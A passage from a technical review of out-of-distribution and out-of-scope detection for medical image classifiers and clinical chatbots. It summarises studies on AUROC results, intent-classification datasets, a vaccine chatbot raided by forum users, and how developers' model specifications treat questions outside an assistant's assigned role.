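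Far-distribution images were easier to detect than near-distribution ones in the first two tests. AUROC was higher on far images for all 24 methods in the cell test and for 22 of the 24 in the brain test. The top softmax probability, the simplest score, was little or no better than guessing on near-distribution images in all three tests.

The surgery test reversed the order for 19 of the 24 methods. An AUROC below 0.5, such as the median of 0.35, means that a score usually ranks an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one. One possible reason is that the classifier had a "no instrument" class, which it scored higher on polyp images than on familiar ones. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so "no instrument" was usually correct, and many of the images were easy to classify even though they came from a different procedure.

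That cannot be the whole explanation, because the top softmax probability also reached only 0.37 on the cataract videos, in which surgeons use unfamiliar instruments. The classifier was overconfident about some near-distribution images too. When it labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average probability was 79% on familiar images but 94% on images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The features of these robotic instruments mostly clustered near those of the grasper, so they did not reveal that the instruments were new.

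### A foot X-ray sent to a chest model

Detection can work very well when an image is obviously out of scope. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) gave a foot X-ray to a chest X-ray classifier. The classifier returned "No finding", with a top probability of 0.541. This was below the researchers' threshold of 0.768, which about 95% of familiar chest images exceed, so the check flagged the foot X-ray.

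The system also used three other scores and flagged an image if any of the four crossed its threshold. For the foot image, the Mahalanobis distance was 71.65, above its threshold of 55.56, and a score based on the raw outputs also crossed its threshold. Entropy, which is high when a classifier's probabilities are uncertain, was 0.262, below its threshold of 0.300, so the system would not have flagged the image on entropy alone.

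In a larger trial with 400 limb X-rays and 400 chest X-rays, the combined check flagged every limb X-ray and wrongly flagged 14 chest X-rays (3.5%). Mahalanobis distance was the best single score, with an AUROC of 0.991, while the others had AUROCs of about 0.96 to 0.97. Because each threshold was set to flag about 5% of familiar images, the combined check's false alarm rate would probably be at least 5% over a longer period.

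A radiologist would immediately notice a foot X-ray, but an automated process might file "No finding" before anyone looked. The trial included no near-distribution images, such as chest X-rays taken from the side, so its near-perfect result is weak evidence of how well detection works on them.

### A changed scanner or a changed disease

The Mahalanobis ensemble did almost as well on near-distribution images as on far ones, which seems to contradict the theory. The cell test helps explain this result. Five of its seven near-distribution groups differ from the training images in scanner or staining as well as in tumour type. On all five, the ensemble's AUROC was about 0.99 or higher, and its false positive rate at the 95% setting was at most 2%. The other two groups came from the same institute as the training images, with the same scanner and staining protocol. On these, the AUROC was 0.72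 and 0.74, and the false positive rate was 84% and 87%.

Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the ensemble relies heavily on changes in how an image was made. Among the leading methods, only the ensemble uses the network's early layers. These layers respond to edges and colours, which a different scanner or stain alters throughout an image. When only the disease changes, the best of 24 methods has about the same AUROC as the near-distribution example in the theory section, where four in five out-of-scope questions went undetected.

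The brain test supports the same conclusion. The ensemble distinguished scans made on the withheld scanner from familiar ones with an AUROC of 1.00, although both sets show the same two diagnoses. Its AUROC on stroke scans was 0.98, but those scans come from other research groups, so the ensemble may have detected their origin rather than the strokes.

When a hospital buys a new scanner, flagging its images as out of scope would be over-refusal. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that these flags can still be useful, because a classifier trained on few images may be inaccurate on a new machine. The chest classifier's results give some support for this concern. Its average AUROC for diagnosis was 0.95 on images from its own dataset and 0.85 on an American one, although the second figure covers fewer conditions.

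However, the two kinds of change need different responses. When a scanner is new, the hospital needs to check the classifier's accuracy on that machine, and could then accept its patients as usual. A clinician needs to read any scan that shows a stroke, however accurate the classifier is at recognising Alzheimer's disease. The hospital cannot tell which response is needed from a single score that rises in both cases.

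Some changes in an image need no response. In the surgery test, the ensemble's AUROC on frames with moderate smoke was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. But the annotators had defined moderate smoke as smoke through which the instrument is still clearly recognisable, so missing it may do little harm.

### Lymphoma in a test for metastases

In *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) studied a near-distribution case that pathologists encounter. When breast cancer may have spread, a pathologist examines a nearby lymph node for metastases. In studies the researchers cite, 1.6% of these biopsies contained lymphoma, a different cancer. They trained several classifiers to detect metastases in lymph-node slides, then tested them on 26 slides of lymphoma.

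Each slide is too large to process at once, so the software cuts it into patches and learns from a single label for the whole slide. The researchers first tried scores that use only the classifier's output, such as entropy. With one set of image features, these scores had an AUROC of about 0.6 in some cases. The classifiers' confidence was nearly as high on lymphoma slides as on the slides they were built for.

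The researchers' own models add an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patch and tries to reconstruct it. The network learns to reconstruct familiar tissue, so a large error suggests the tissue is unfamiliar. One version uses this error directly, and another estimates how probable the patch is under the training data. Averaged over the patches of a slide, these scores separated lymphoma almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 in the paper's summary. The existing classifiers also improved considerably when the researchers switched to features from a model trained on more than 100 million pathology images.

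It is less certain that the autoencoders detected lymphoma. The dataset description doesn't specify which laboratory prepared the lymphoma slides. If they came from a different laboratory than the metastasis slides, differences in staining or scanning could account for some of the separation. The scores of individual patches overlapped, and the slides separated clearly only after averaging. Averaging would amplify a slight colour difference present in every patch, but also the signal from a disease that has spread throughout the node. Lymphoma often replaces much of a node, so a real difference in tissue is also plausible.

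Testing the detector on healthy lymph nodes from the laboratory that prepared the lymphoma slides would help show whether it responds to disease or to differences between laboratories. It should accept the healthy nodes if it responds to disease, but would flag them if it responds to the laboratory.

The study also contains a smaller reversal, in which far-distribution tissue was harder to detect than near-distribution tissue. With the first set of features, the simpler autoencoder detected lymphoma almost perfectly but did no better than existing methods at distinguishing prostate tissue from lymph nodes, which should be the easier task. This result makes more sense if the autoencoder's score depends on other properties of the slides as well as on how different the tissue is.

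### Rare skin conditions

The earlier paper *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) avoided much of this problem by taking both groups from the same source, photographs of 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. It treated the 26 most common skin conditions as in scope and 199 rarer ones as out of scope. Medical assistants took the photographs with ordinary digital cameras, so lighting and background varied widely within both groups.

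According to Roy and colleagues, most earlier work on dermatology had focused on easier cases, such as poor-quality photographs or images that did not show skin. Their own task was near-distribution because a common rash and a rare one can look very similar. The 26 common conditions on the classifier's list made up about 80% of the cases in the original collection, so the rare conditions, though individually uncommon, together accounted for roughly one case in five.

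Roy and colleagues trained the classifier on some of the rare conditions. They gave each one its own class instead of grouping them all into one "anything else" class, and also trained the network to distinguish common conditions from rare ones. They report that this outperformed leading methods that also used rare examples in training.

Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions between training, tuning and testing, with no condition in more than one group, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising a rare disease it had already seen. They point out that this may underestimate performance in a clinic, where some rare cases would belong to conditions in the training set. They also balanced the groups by how dangerous each condition is if left untreated, since missing a serious disease is much worse than missing a harmless rash.

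### Why rankings from photographs did not carry over

Gutbrod and colleagues found that ImageNet results are probably a poor guide to choosing a detection method for medical images. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs that researchers often use to compare such methods. The methods that ranked first, third and fourth on near-distribution medical images had the three lowest AUROCs on near-distribution images in the ImageNet test. The Mahalanobis ensemble scored only 0.54 on that test. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing a score, had the highest AUROC there, at 0.81, but averaged only 0.60 on the medical images.

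Scores based on features generally did better on medical images, while scores based on the classifier's outputs did better on photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less, so familiar ones form compact groups and a new image stands out. The typical spread in pixel brightness was about 0.15 in the cell and surgery images and 0.23 in ImageNet. The medical classifiers also had only a few classes, compared with ImageNet's thousand.

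The mix of scanners and laboratories could also help explain the ensemble's advantage on medical images. Everyday photographs come from many cameras and settings, so a method that looks for differences in how images were produced is less useful on them. If so, part of the ensemble's advantage would disappear in a hospital where every image comes from the same machine.

### Models that compare images with text

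Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions. To classify a scan, such a model compares the scan's embedding with those of written descriptions, such as "an eye image showing diabetic retinopathy", and picks the closest description. Low similarity to every description could be a sign that the scan is out of scope.

Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested out-of-distribution detection on eye images, lung tissue and chest scans. They tried to detect diseases missing from the model's list of descriptions, changes in how the images were made, and everyday photographs from ImageNet. With a standard similarity score and no further training, the AUROC for missing diseases was between 0.54 and 0.56 in all three areas, barely better than chance despite the model's training on medical language.

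The researchers then used descriptions that covered anatomy and the appearance of lesions as well as the disease. GPT-4o, a general language model, wrote these and clinicians checked them. This raised the AUROC for missing diseases to between 0.63 and 0.71. When the researchers also trained on 50 labelled examples per class, the best AUROCs were 0.74 for eyes, 0.78 for chests and 0.69 for lung tissue.

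The richer descriptions sometimes made obviously out-of-scope images harder to detect. For chest scans, one version lowered the AUROC for detecting everyday photographs from 0.63 to 0.13, meaning that a photograph was scored as more familiar than a real chest scan about 87% of the time. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assign nearly all everyday photographs to a single medical category with high confidence. A general model with little medical training detected the photographs with an AUROC of 0.99 but could not classify the medical images.

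A single score may not detect both everyday photographs and unfamiliar diseases well, so a hospital could use a simple check of image type for the photographs and a different method for the diseases.

*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports better results from adding several components to a vision-language model, including artificial out-of-distribution examples. The AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.91 on a collection of bowel tissue images, but only from 0.70 to 0.73 and from 0.79 to 0.86 on two collections of skin images. The false positive rate at the 95% setting was still 38% on the bowel tissue images, and 74% and 56% on the two skin collections.

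### What held-out datasets can show about a clinic

Researchers use a held-out dataset only to test a classifier, not to train it. If a method fails to detect an unseen disease in such a test, that is good evidence of a weakness. Success is harder to interpret, because the training and held-out datasets may also differ in ways unrelated to the disease.

The grades are partly a matter of convention. Ju and colleagues classify both a CT scan sent to a chest X-ray model and colon tissue sent to a lung-tissue model as changes in how the image was made, which is a milder grade. Gutbrod and colleagues, however, count CT as near-distribution, and a different organ is far-distribution in the brain test. Averages for "near" images therefore can't be compared directly between studies.

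A reviewer of Ju and colleagues' paper for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, objected that everyday photographs may not represent the images a deployed system receives, and that no outside experts had validated the test's difficulty. The researchers replied that they had consulted medical experts when choosing the clinical cases and had included photographs mainly for consistency with earlier work.

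Some methods also used data that a hospital would lack. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their detection methods on a separate portion of the near-distribution datasets, and the Mahalanobis ensemble learned its layer weights from examples that included out-of-distribution images. A hospital can collect scans of strokes and gliomas, but not examples of a problem that nobody has thought of. Roy and colleagues' separation of rare conditions better reflects that situation.

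The familiar images can be too uniform as well. In the surgery test, all 427 of them came from a single operation. Another surgeon's video might score quite differently, even with the same instruments. Researchers also exclude cases that a clinic cannot. Gutbrod and colleagues left out poor-quality stroke scans, and Roy and colleagues removed cases with more than one skin condition. In practice, a patient can have both Alzheimer's disease and a stroke. The classifier's question still applies to that patient's scan, but the scan also contains something the classifier cannot report.

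Finally, test sets rarely have a realistic ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images. In the surgery test, the average unfamiliar dataset had 59 times as many images as the familiar one, while a clinic mostly receives familiar images. AUROC does not depend on this ratio, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose a laboratory examines 1,000 lymph nodes, of which 16 contain lymphoma (the 1.6% rate above). If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides would catch 13 or 14 of the 16. It would also flag 49 of the other 984, so more than three in four of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if a pathologist needs only a minute to dismiss each one, but none of these studies measured that time or whether pathologists would keep paying attention to the alarms.

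## Experiments with filters placed before the answer

Much of the early research on text gates concerned assistants that carry out a fixed list of tasks, such as moving money or setting reminders. An intent classifier decides which task a request calls for, much as the knee assistant's topic classifier sorts questions into washing, exercise and so on. Unless the classifier can reject requests, it will match every one to a task on the list.

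### The CLINC150 dataset

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as CLINC150, for measuring how well classifiers recognise requests that match none of their listed intents (types of request). Crowd workers wrote its 22,500 in-scope requests, which cover 150 intents in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking, and its 1,200 out-of-scope requests. Some of the out-of-scope requests were failed attempts at in-scope ones, and workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics taken from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the responses to those prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

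The researchers compared three schemes: adding a 151st class trained on out-of-scope examples, rejecting any request whose top probability falls below a threshold, and putting a separate yes-or-no classifier in front of the intent classifier. With a threshold, the language model BERT assigned 96.2% of in-scope requests to the right intent but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. The Rasa toolkit, using the 151st class, caught 66% of out-of-scope requests, the highest rate in the study, and got 90.9% of in-scope requests right.

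When Larson and colleagues raised the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250, BERT's catch rate with the 151st class rose from 40.3% to 59.2%. They also added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope examples for the yes-or-no classifier. BERT then caught 40.4% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 46.5% without the added sentences, although the two versions also used different amounts of in-scope data. Some weaker classifiers improved with the Wikipedia sentences. Given these mixed results, distant examples are an unreliable substitute for realistic ones.

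CLINC150 is still in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) includes it among three test datasets.

### Requests from the same domain

An assistant that covers only banking has many more closely related questions outside its scope than one that covers ten domains, but CLINC150 includes few of them. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of its out-of-scope requests and found only four related to banking and none about credit cards.

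They made a harder test by removing some intents from a domain and treating them as out of scope. Their banking classifier learned ten intents, including paying a bill and asking how much a bill is. Requests for five similar intents, including asking when a bill is due, served as the near-distribution test, and CLINC150's original out-of-scope requests served as the far-distribution test.

With five training examples per intent, the language model RoBERTa rejected 97% of far-distribution requests and 78% of near-distribution ones, while handling 84% of in-scope requests correctly in both tests. The share of its rejections that were correct also fell, from 93% to 79%, largely because the near-distribution test contained fewer requests to reject, 350 against 1,000. Both percentages imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 75 of the 500 in-scope requests.

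The task was harder with more intents and finer distinctions between them. On a dataset with 50 in-scope banking intents and ten training examples of each, RoBERTa caught 94% of far-distribution requests while handling 70% of in-scope requests correctly. For near-distribution requests, even at the best threshold, it caught 79% and handled 60% of in-scope requests correctly.

To test whether shared keywords caused the confusion, the researchers hid the five words that each confusing pair of intents most often had in common, but most of the confusion remained. In one request, a user asked which day they needed to pay a water bill. Even with "need", "know", "pay" and "bill" hidden, RoBERTa classed it as a question about the bill's amount, with a probability of 0.84. Training on all the available examples instead of five per intent made the model more confident about near-distribution requests.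 A hospital that collects more questions from knee patients may therefore get a classifier that is better at sorting topics but whose confidence is no better at identifying questions from hip patients.

### A filter fitted to a knowledge base

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues designed a small filter for RAG assistants, which have documents instead of a list of intents. The filter checks only whether a question can be answered and leaves policy to other software. They tested it on a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot called VIRA, on 629 questions and answers about substance use, and on 14 public collections of questions about subjects such as chess, cooking and law. For the two health subjects, the knowledge base consists of answers that experts wrote or approved.

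The filter works as follows:

1. An encoder turns every document in the knowledge base into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The program keeps the top 200.
3. It narrows these to *m* directions. It can keep those with the most variation, or use a statistical test to find those on which in-scope and out-of-scope training questions differ most clearly.
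4. It converts each new question's embedding *e<sub>q</sub>* into *m* coordinates, where the rows of *P<sub>m</sub>* are the chosen directions:

*e*′<sub>*q*</sub> = *e<sub>q</sub>* *P<sub>m</sub>*<sup>T</sup>

5. A simple classifier labels the question from these coordinates.

The simplest classifier takes a majority vote among the training questions within a given distance of the new question. If there are none, the classifier rejects the new question. The researchers also tried standard methods such as a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two labelled groups. Unlike the three scores in the theory section, these classifiers all learn from examples of both in-scope and out-of-scope questions.

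The ball and its variants typically needed fewer than 15 coordinates, few enough for a developer to inspect. One direction in the COVID-19 data picked out questions about who can have the vaccine, and another picked out questions about quantities, such as the number of doses.

PCA could remove the information needed to detect a near-distribution question. The knee assistant's leaflets are all about knees, so their embeddings probably vary little in the direction that separates knees from hips. PCA would rank that direction low, and the statistical test can select only from the 200 directions that PCA keeps. The main experiments would not have exposed this problem, because their out-of-scope questions came from the other subjects in the collection, and a vaccine question is easy to tell from one about chess.

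### A raid on a vaccine chatbot

Another test used hostile messages sent to VIRA when users of the internet forum 4chan raided the chatbot one day. The researchers labelled 201 of these messages by whether the knowledge base could answer them. They also had GPT-4o write brief attacks, some about COVID-19 and some about other subjects.

The table shows the share of questions each detector labelled correctly. ODIN adjusts a classifier's probabilities and slightly alters the input to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

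| Detector | Questions from other subjects | Attacks written by GPT-4o | Raid messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.976 | 0.893 | 0.607 |
| ODIN | 0.966 | 0.849 | 0.353 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.761 |
| Ball around the question | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.761 |

No detector in the study clearly beat a rule of refusing every raid message. The ball method found a training question nearby for only 0.4% of these messages, so it rejected almost all of them. Because refusing every message is right exactly as often as messages are out of scope, the ball method's score suggests that roughly three-quarters of the labelled messages were out of scope. No detector scored above 0.771, and the SVM and ODIN did considerably worse than refusing everything.

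The drop can't all be attributed to nearness, because other things changed too. The raiders wrote in a different style from people with sincere questions about vaccines, and many of their messages were abusive. The mix of in-scope and out-of-scope messages also changed, which alone can change accuracy substantially. The detectors in the last two columns were trained on GPT-4o's attacks instead of questions about other subjects. A cleaner test of nearness would use polite medical questions that fall just outside the knowledge base.

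The raid is better evidence that a filter trained on one kind of out-of-scope question can fail on another. An SVM trained on questions about other subjects was almost perfect on new questions of that kind, but caught only 62% of GPT-4o's attacks. The SVM in the table, whose training data included such attacks, did much better on them but failed on the raid.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers told GPT-4o to write out-of-scope attacks, questions that the chatbot should not answer, and one was whether COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. But a service that addresses worries about vaccines could well have a good answer to that question. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that generated questions may separate too cleanly from in-scope ones, leaving few hard cases near the boundary.

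### A small filter against GPT-4o

The researchers then compared their filters with GPT-4o, prompted to judge whether each question was in scope. The test had 150 messages from the raid and 150 in-scope questions that GPT-4o had reworded to share as few words as possible with the originals. The best small filter used a Gaussian mixture model, which represents data as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

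| | Small filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope questions accepted, of 150 | 134 | 126 |
| Out-of-scope questions caught, of 150 | 48 | 89 |
| Time per question | 26 microseconds | 3.2 seconds |

The small filter let through 102 of the 150 out-of-scope messages. If the scores followed the normal curves in the theory section, the small filter's results would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.71 and GPT-4o's to about 0.81. The times exclude computing the embedding, which a RAG system needs anyway.

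GPT-4o caught more out-of-scope questions than the small filter, but it also refused more in-scope ones. If the knee assistant received 900 in-scope questions and 100 out-of-scope ones, and the two gates performed as they did here, GPT-4o would catch 59 of the out-of-scope questions and the small filter 32. GPT-4o would also refuse 144 in-scope questions, compared with 96 for the small filter. With GPT-4o, the hospital would therefore stop 27 more out-of-scope questions but wrongly refuse 48 more in-scope ones. The trade-off would be much more favourable if most incoming questions were out of scope, as during a raid.

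Better prompts made little difference. Across eight set-ups, including step-by-step reasoning, an automatically optimised prompt and a majority vote over five runs, GPT-4o caught between 73 and 89 of the 150. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

Some filters in the comparison were also sensitive to wording. The ball method accepted only 73 of the 150 reworded in-scope questions, and the SVM accepted 107. All of these began as ordinary vaccine questions, so such a filter would refuse many patients just because they phrased a question differently.

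The researchers also drew the 150 "out-of-scope" messages from the larger raid collection, which they knew contained some answerable ones, so some of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions. People rated the relevance of the answers at 4.54 out of 5 for the messages that the small filter let through and 4.04 for those it caught. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter's errors are relatively benign. But users have little reason to doubt an answer that looks relevant, so the ratings offer little reassurance when such an answer is wrong.

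### True statements that do not answer the question

To see how bad the answers are when the gate fails, the researchers had GPT-4o answer all 300 questions using the three closest matches from the knowledge base, and two people rated each answer. Relevance averaged 4.71 for in-scope questions and 4.37 for out-of-scope ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Correctness was nearly the same for both, at 4.43 and 4.38.

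This result is evidence against the simplest account of the danger, that a model starts saying false things when it answers questions outside its knowledge base. A general model contains a good deal of information about vaccines even without the knowledge base, and most of what it wrote was true. This suggests a lower value for the error rate in the theory section's product of five factors.

But "correct" had a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o, which also served as a judge, scored correctness without seeing the question. An answer telling a hip patient how far to bend a new knee would get full marks. The error would have to show up in the relevance score, and it might not, because the answer is on the right topic and addresses the patient's words.

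The finding about correctness is also less stable than the one about relevance. The researchers had excluded 18 answers whose correctness they thought nobody could judge scientifically. With these included, the average correctness score GPT-4o gave fell from 4.75 on in-scope questions to 4.47 on out-of-scope ones, while the human scores still showed no clear difference. On substance use, human correctness scores fell from 4.33 to 4.09, which could be chance. When the researchers had GPT-4o write those answers instead of the older model they had used, the scores GPT-4o gave as a judge fell from 4.84 to 4.41, which probably was not chance. Two open models that answered the COVID-19 questions showed almost no drop.

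Unlike a normal assistant, the answering model was also told never to refuse. The researchers gave it a persona that disregards danger so that it would answer as many questions as possible. Their results therefore describe an assistant whose only protection is the filter. Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Even if none of 150 answers had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could plausibly have been as high as 2%.

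### Similarity scores in a midwifery assistant

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant that a nurse-midwife in Zanzibar could use offline on a phone or tablet. It finds the three passages closest to the question among 63,650 from 87 clinical guideline documents and gives them to a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B. The system is a research prototype, and a planned field test did not go ahead, so all the results come from test questions.

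The model's most obvious fault at first was over-refusal. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, it replied with some version of "see a doctor" 32.7% of the time. Ren rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician and to require first-line treatment before advice to refer. The rate of such replies fell to 3.2%, and the share of expected key facts in the answers doubled from 0.14 to 0.28. But the share of answers that another model classified as potentially harmful rose from 12.8% to 15.7%.

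Surprisingly, with the new prompt, the model conveyed more of the key facts without any retrieved passages (0.33) than with them (0.28). An earlier version also did worse with retrieval on 23,241 multiple-choice questions, many of them about general medicine rather than the guidelines' subject. It scored 53.7% without the maternity passages and 51.9% with them. A gate that left out poor passages might therefore improve the answers. Unlike the gates discussed so far, it would not refuse the question.

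Ren checked whether the similarity between question and passage could serve this purpose. Another language model graded the 20 closest passages for each Kenyan case from 0 to 6 for relevance. Similarity separated passages graded 3 or more from the rest with an AUROC of 0.72, the figure used in the theory section's near-distribution example. This test concerned passages rather than whole questions, but the problem is comparable because every passage had ranked near the top of a search of more than 60,000, so even the irrelevant ones resembled the question.

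The following table applies the study's cutoffs to 1,000 such passages, of which about 200 are fully relevant (graded 5 or 6).

| Similarity cutoff | Passages kept | Fully relevant among them | Fully relevant passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 700 | 182 | about 20 |
| 0.55 | 360 | 124 | about 75 |
| 0.60 | 110 | 45 | about 155 |

The loosest cutoff kept nearly all the fully relevant passages, but they made up only about a quarter of what it kept. The strictest cutoff discarded more than three-quarters of the fully relevant passages, and most of what it kept was still not fully relevant. Comparing the top passage's similarity with that of the others was even less useful, with an AUROC of 0.57.

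A gate also needs to predict whether the passages will improve the answer, not just whether they are relevant. On 300 questions, similarity predicted this no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). A perfect gate would have raised the share of key facts from 0.297 to 0.354. The experiment used the old prompt and Gemma 3n, a model that Ren rejected because it gave more dangerous answers, so the result might differ in the chosen configuration.

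One pair of questions shows how a search can go wrong. Both ask how to treat a 20-year-old in the second trimester of her first pregnancy, but one says she has "severe nausea" and the other says she has "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy.

For "severe nausea", the search found a section on treatment, and the assistant named three anti-nausea drugs and a full set of tests. For "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search found the definition section of the same source, a study exercise in which students had to look up the treatment, and a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one, and the assistant's answer was correspondingly vague.

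The technical term matched passages that discuss it, whether or not they help with treatment. Both questions were in scope and the guidelines could answer both, so a gate that refused the second would have been wrong. Ren suggests removing material such as study exercises from the knowledge base and rewriting questions in the guidelines' vocabulary. To measure confidence, the study recommends examining the answering model, for example by checking whether it answers consistently when asked repeatedly.

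### A gate for three kinds of question

Guo, Alsharid and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a filter in *A visually grounded language model for fetal ultrasound understanding*. Their assistant, Sonomate, answers sonographers' questions about fetal ultrasound images and videos. For still images, a small classifier sorts each question into one of three types: measurements, stage of pregnancy, or anatomy. If no type's probability reaches a threshold, Sonomate replies that it can't answer.

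The out-of-scope test questions were near-distribution, since they concerned fetal ultrasound but none of the three types. The researchers tried thresholds between 0.8 and 0.99 on the top softmax probability, and at 0.97 the gate rejected all of these questions. The same simple score was little or no better than guessing on near-distribution medical images.

The accepted questions were narrow, which probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues wrote five templates for each type and had ChatGPT turn them into 200 variants. They randomly assigned three-quarters of the questions to training and the rest to testing, so the in-scope test questions, unlike the out-of-scope ones, closely resembled the training questions. The gate also performed well on misspelt and paraphrased questions, but a program had produced those from the same material. Questions that sonographers type during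 a scan would be a harder test.

A gate can filter questions more easily when the system accepts only a few well-defined kinds. A hospital could restrict its knee assistant in this way, for instance by offering a menu of questions that the leaflets answer. Patients whose problem isn't on the menu would then need another way to get help.

After Sonomate accepts a question, it substitutes the most similar question from the training set and answers that instead. This helps with unusual phrasing, but it could make a mistake at the gate worse. If a sonographer asked whether the placenta lies too low and the gate let the question through, the system might substitute a question about whether the image shows a placenta. A "yes" would then be correct for the substitute but might be wrong for the original. Showing the substitute question alongside the answer would give the user a chance to notice the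 change.

### Using a larger model only when needed

A small classifier is fast and a large model is often better at judging unfamiliar questions, so several designs combine them. None of the experiments below involved a clinical system.

Sali and Toraman had a small classifier choose the most likely intent and then asked GPT-4o only whether the request matched it. On the banking queries where a confidence threshold had caught 42.5% of unseen types, GPT-4o alone caught 54.9% when it chose from the whole list of intents with ten examples of each. The combination caught 62.7% with a neutral prompt and 84.0% with a prompt that told GPT-4o to be sceptical. The sceptical prompt also lowered the in-scope F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken assignments, from 93.0 to 89.7.

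Checking one proposed match seems easier than choosing among dozens, and smaller models gained the most from the change. On CLINC150 with half the intents held out, Llama 3.1 70B caught 56.8% of unseen types when it chose from the full list and 95.1% when it only checked the classifier's choice. The knee assistant could likewise ask a larger model whether the closest leaflet passage answers the question.

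This design still sends every request to the large model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) send only the uncertain ones. Their small classifier first picks an intent. A separate program learns typical patterns in the embeddings of the training requests and measures the error when it uses those patterns to reconstruct the new request's embedding. If the error exceeds a threshold, a language model with 8 billion parameters receives the classifier's top three intents and picks one or declares the request out of scope.

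The researchers taught the larger model to reject requests without collecting any out-of-scope examples. They took in-scope requests, showed the model three wrong intents for each, and made "out of scope" the right answer. On requests from their live system, all sent to the larger model, this training raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40% to 70%. Only about half of the model's rejections were right, both before and after the training.

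Routing limits the catch rate because the small classifier cannot reject requests, so any out-of-scope request it does not forward to the larger model gets an answer. On real requests to a shop selling fitness supplements, the most economical setting forwarded 70% of the out-of-scope requests, so the system missed at least 30%. The most cautious setting forwarded 96%, but the system as a whole caught 74%, so most of its misses were the larger model's errors.

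About 68% of the test requests for an online gaming service were out of scope, far more than the 10% in the knee example. Zaera and colleagues compared their system on these requests with an earlier one built specifically for out-of-scope detection. The earlier system caught 95% of out-of-scope requests but handled only 41% of in-scope requests correctly, while theirs caught 75% and handled 56% correctly. A hospital would probably find neither acceptable, since both mishandled a large share of in-scope requests.

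Uncertainty-based routing works best for questions that look unfamiliar, but many near-distribution questions look familiar. The classifier gave the wrong intent a probability of 0.84 for a masked question about a bill's due date, so it would have kept that question under many confidence thresholds. The small classifier would probably also keep the hip patient's question about showering, and even if it forwarded the question, the larger model would receive only the same ambiguous text.

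## Tests of language models assigned a single role

The developers of many clinical assistants describe a general language model's role in the system prompt and rely on that same model, rather than a separate filter, to recognise questions outside the role.

### Why a model answers requests next to its role

Suppose the knee assistant's system prompt contains only "You help patients recover from knee replacement", and a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The model's training text almost certainly covered both drugs, so it can answer fluently. Developers have also trained it to be helpful, and refusing a polite question about painkillers looks unhelpful. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model may also answer because the question comes immediately before its response, which may weaken the effect of earlier instructions.

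Developers' published rules can also favor answering questions that a model's assigned role doesn't explicitly cover. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Claude should generally help with requests that an operator's system prompt neither covers nor excludes, and judge what falls "within the spirit of the operator's instructions". The operator is whoever builds a product on the model, in this case the hospital. For example, if a software company uses Claude for customer service and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically answer.

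The hip patient's question about showering fits this description. The prompt doesn't mention hips, but a model could reasonably conclude that the hospital would want to help one of its patients. Under the rules, a model should be more cautious when an answer could do harm. In one example, a user who claims to be a nurse asks about medication overdoses. A customer service model should probably hesitate and point to better resources, while a general assistant should probably answer.

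Operators may restrict Claude to their core use. A prompt such as "Answer only patients who have had a knee replacement, and refer everyone else to their own ward" leaves much less room for interpretation. Whatever the operator writes, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with and direct them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks its models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address" and to be faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within those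 constraints. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". Under either company's approach, a prompt that never mentions hip patients gives the model little evidence of what the hospital wants.

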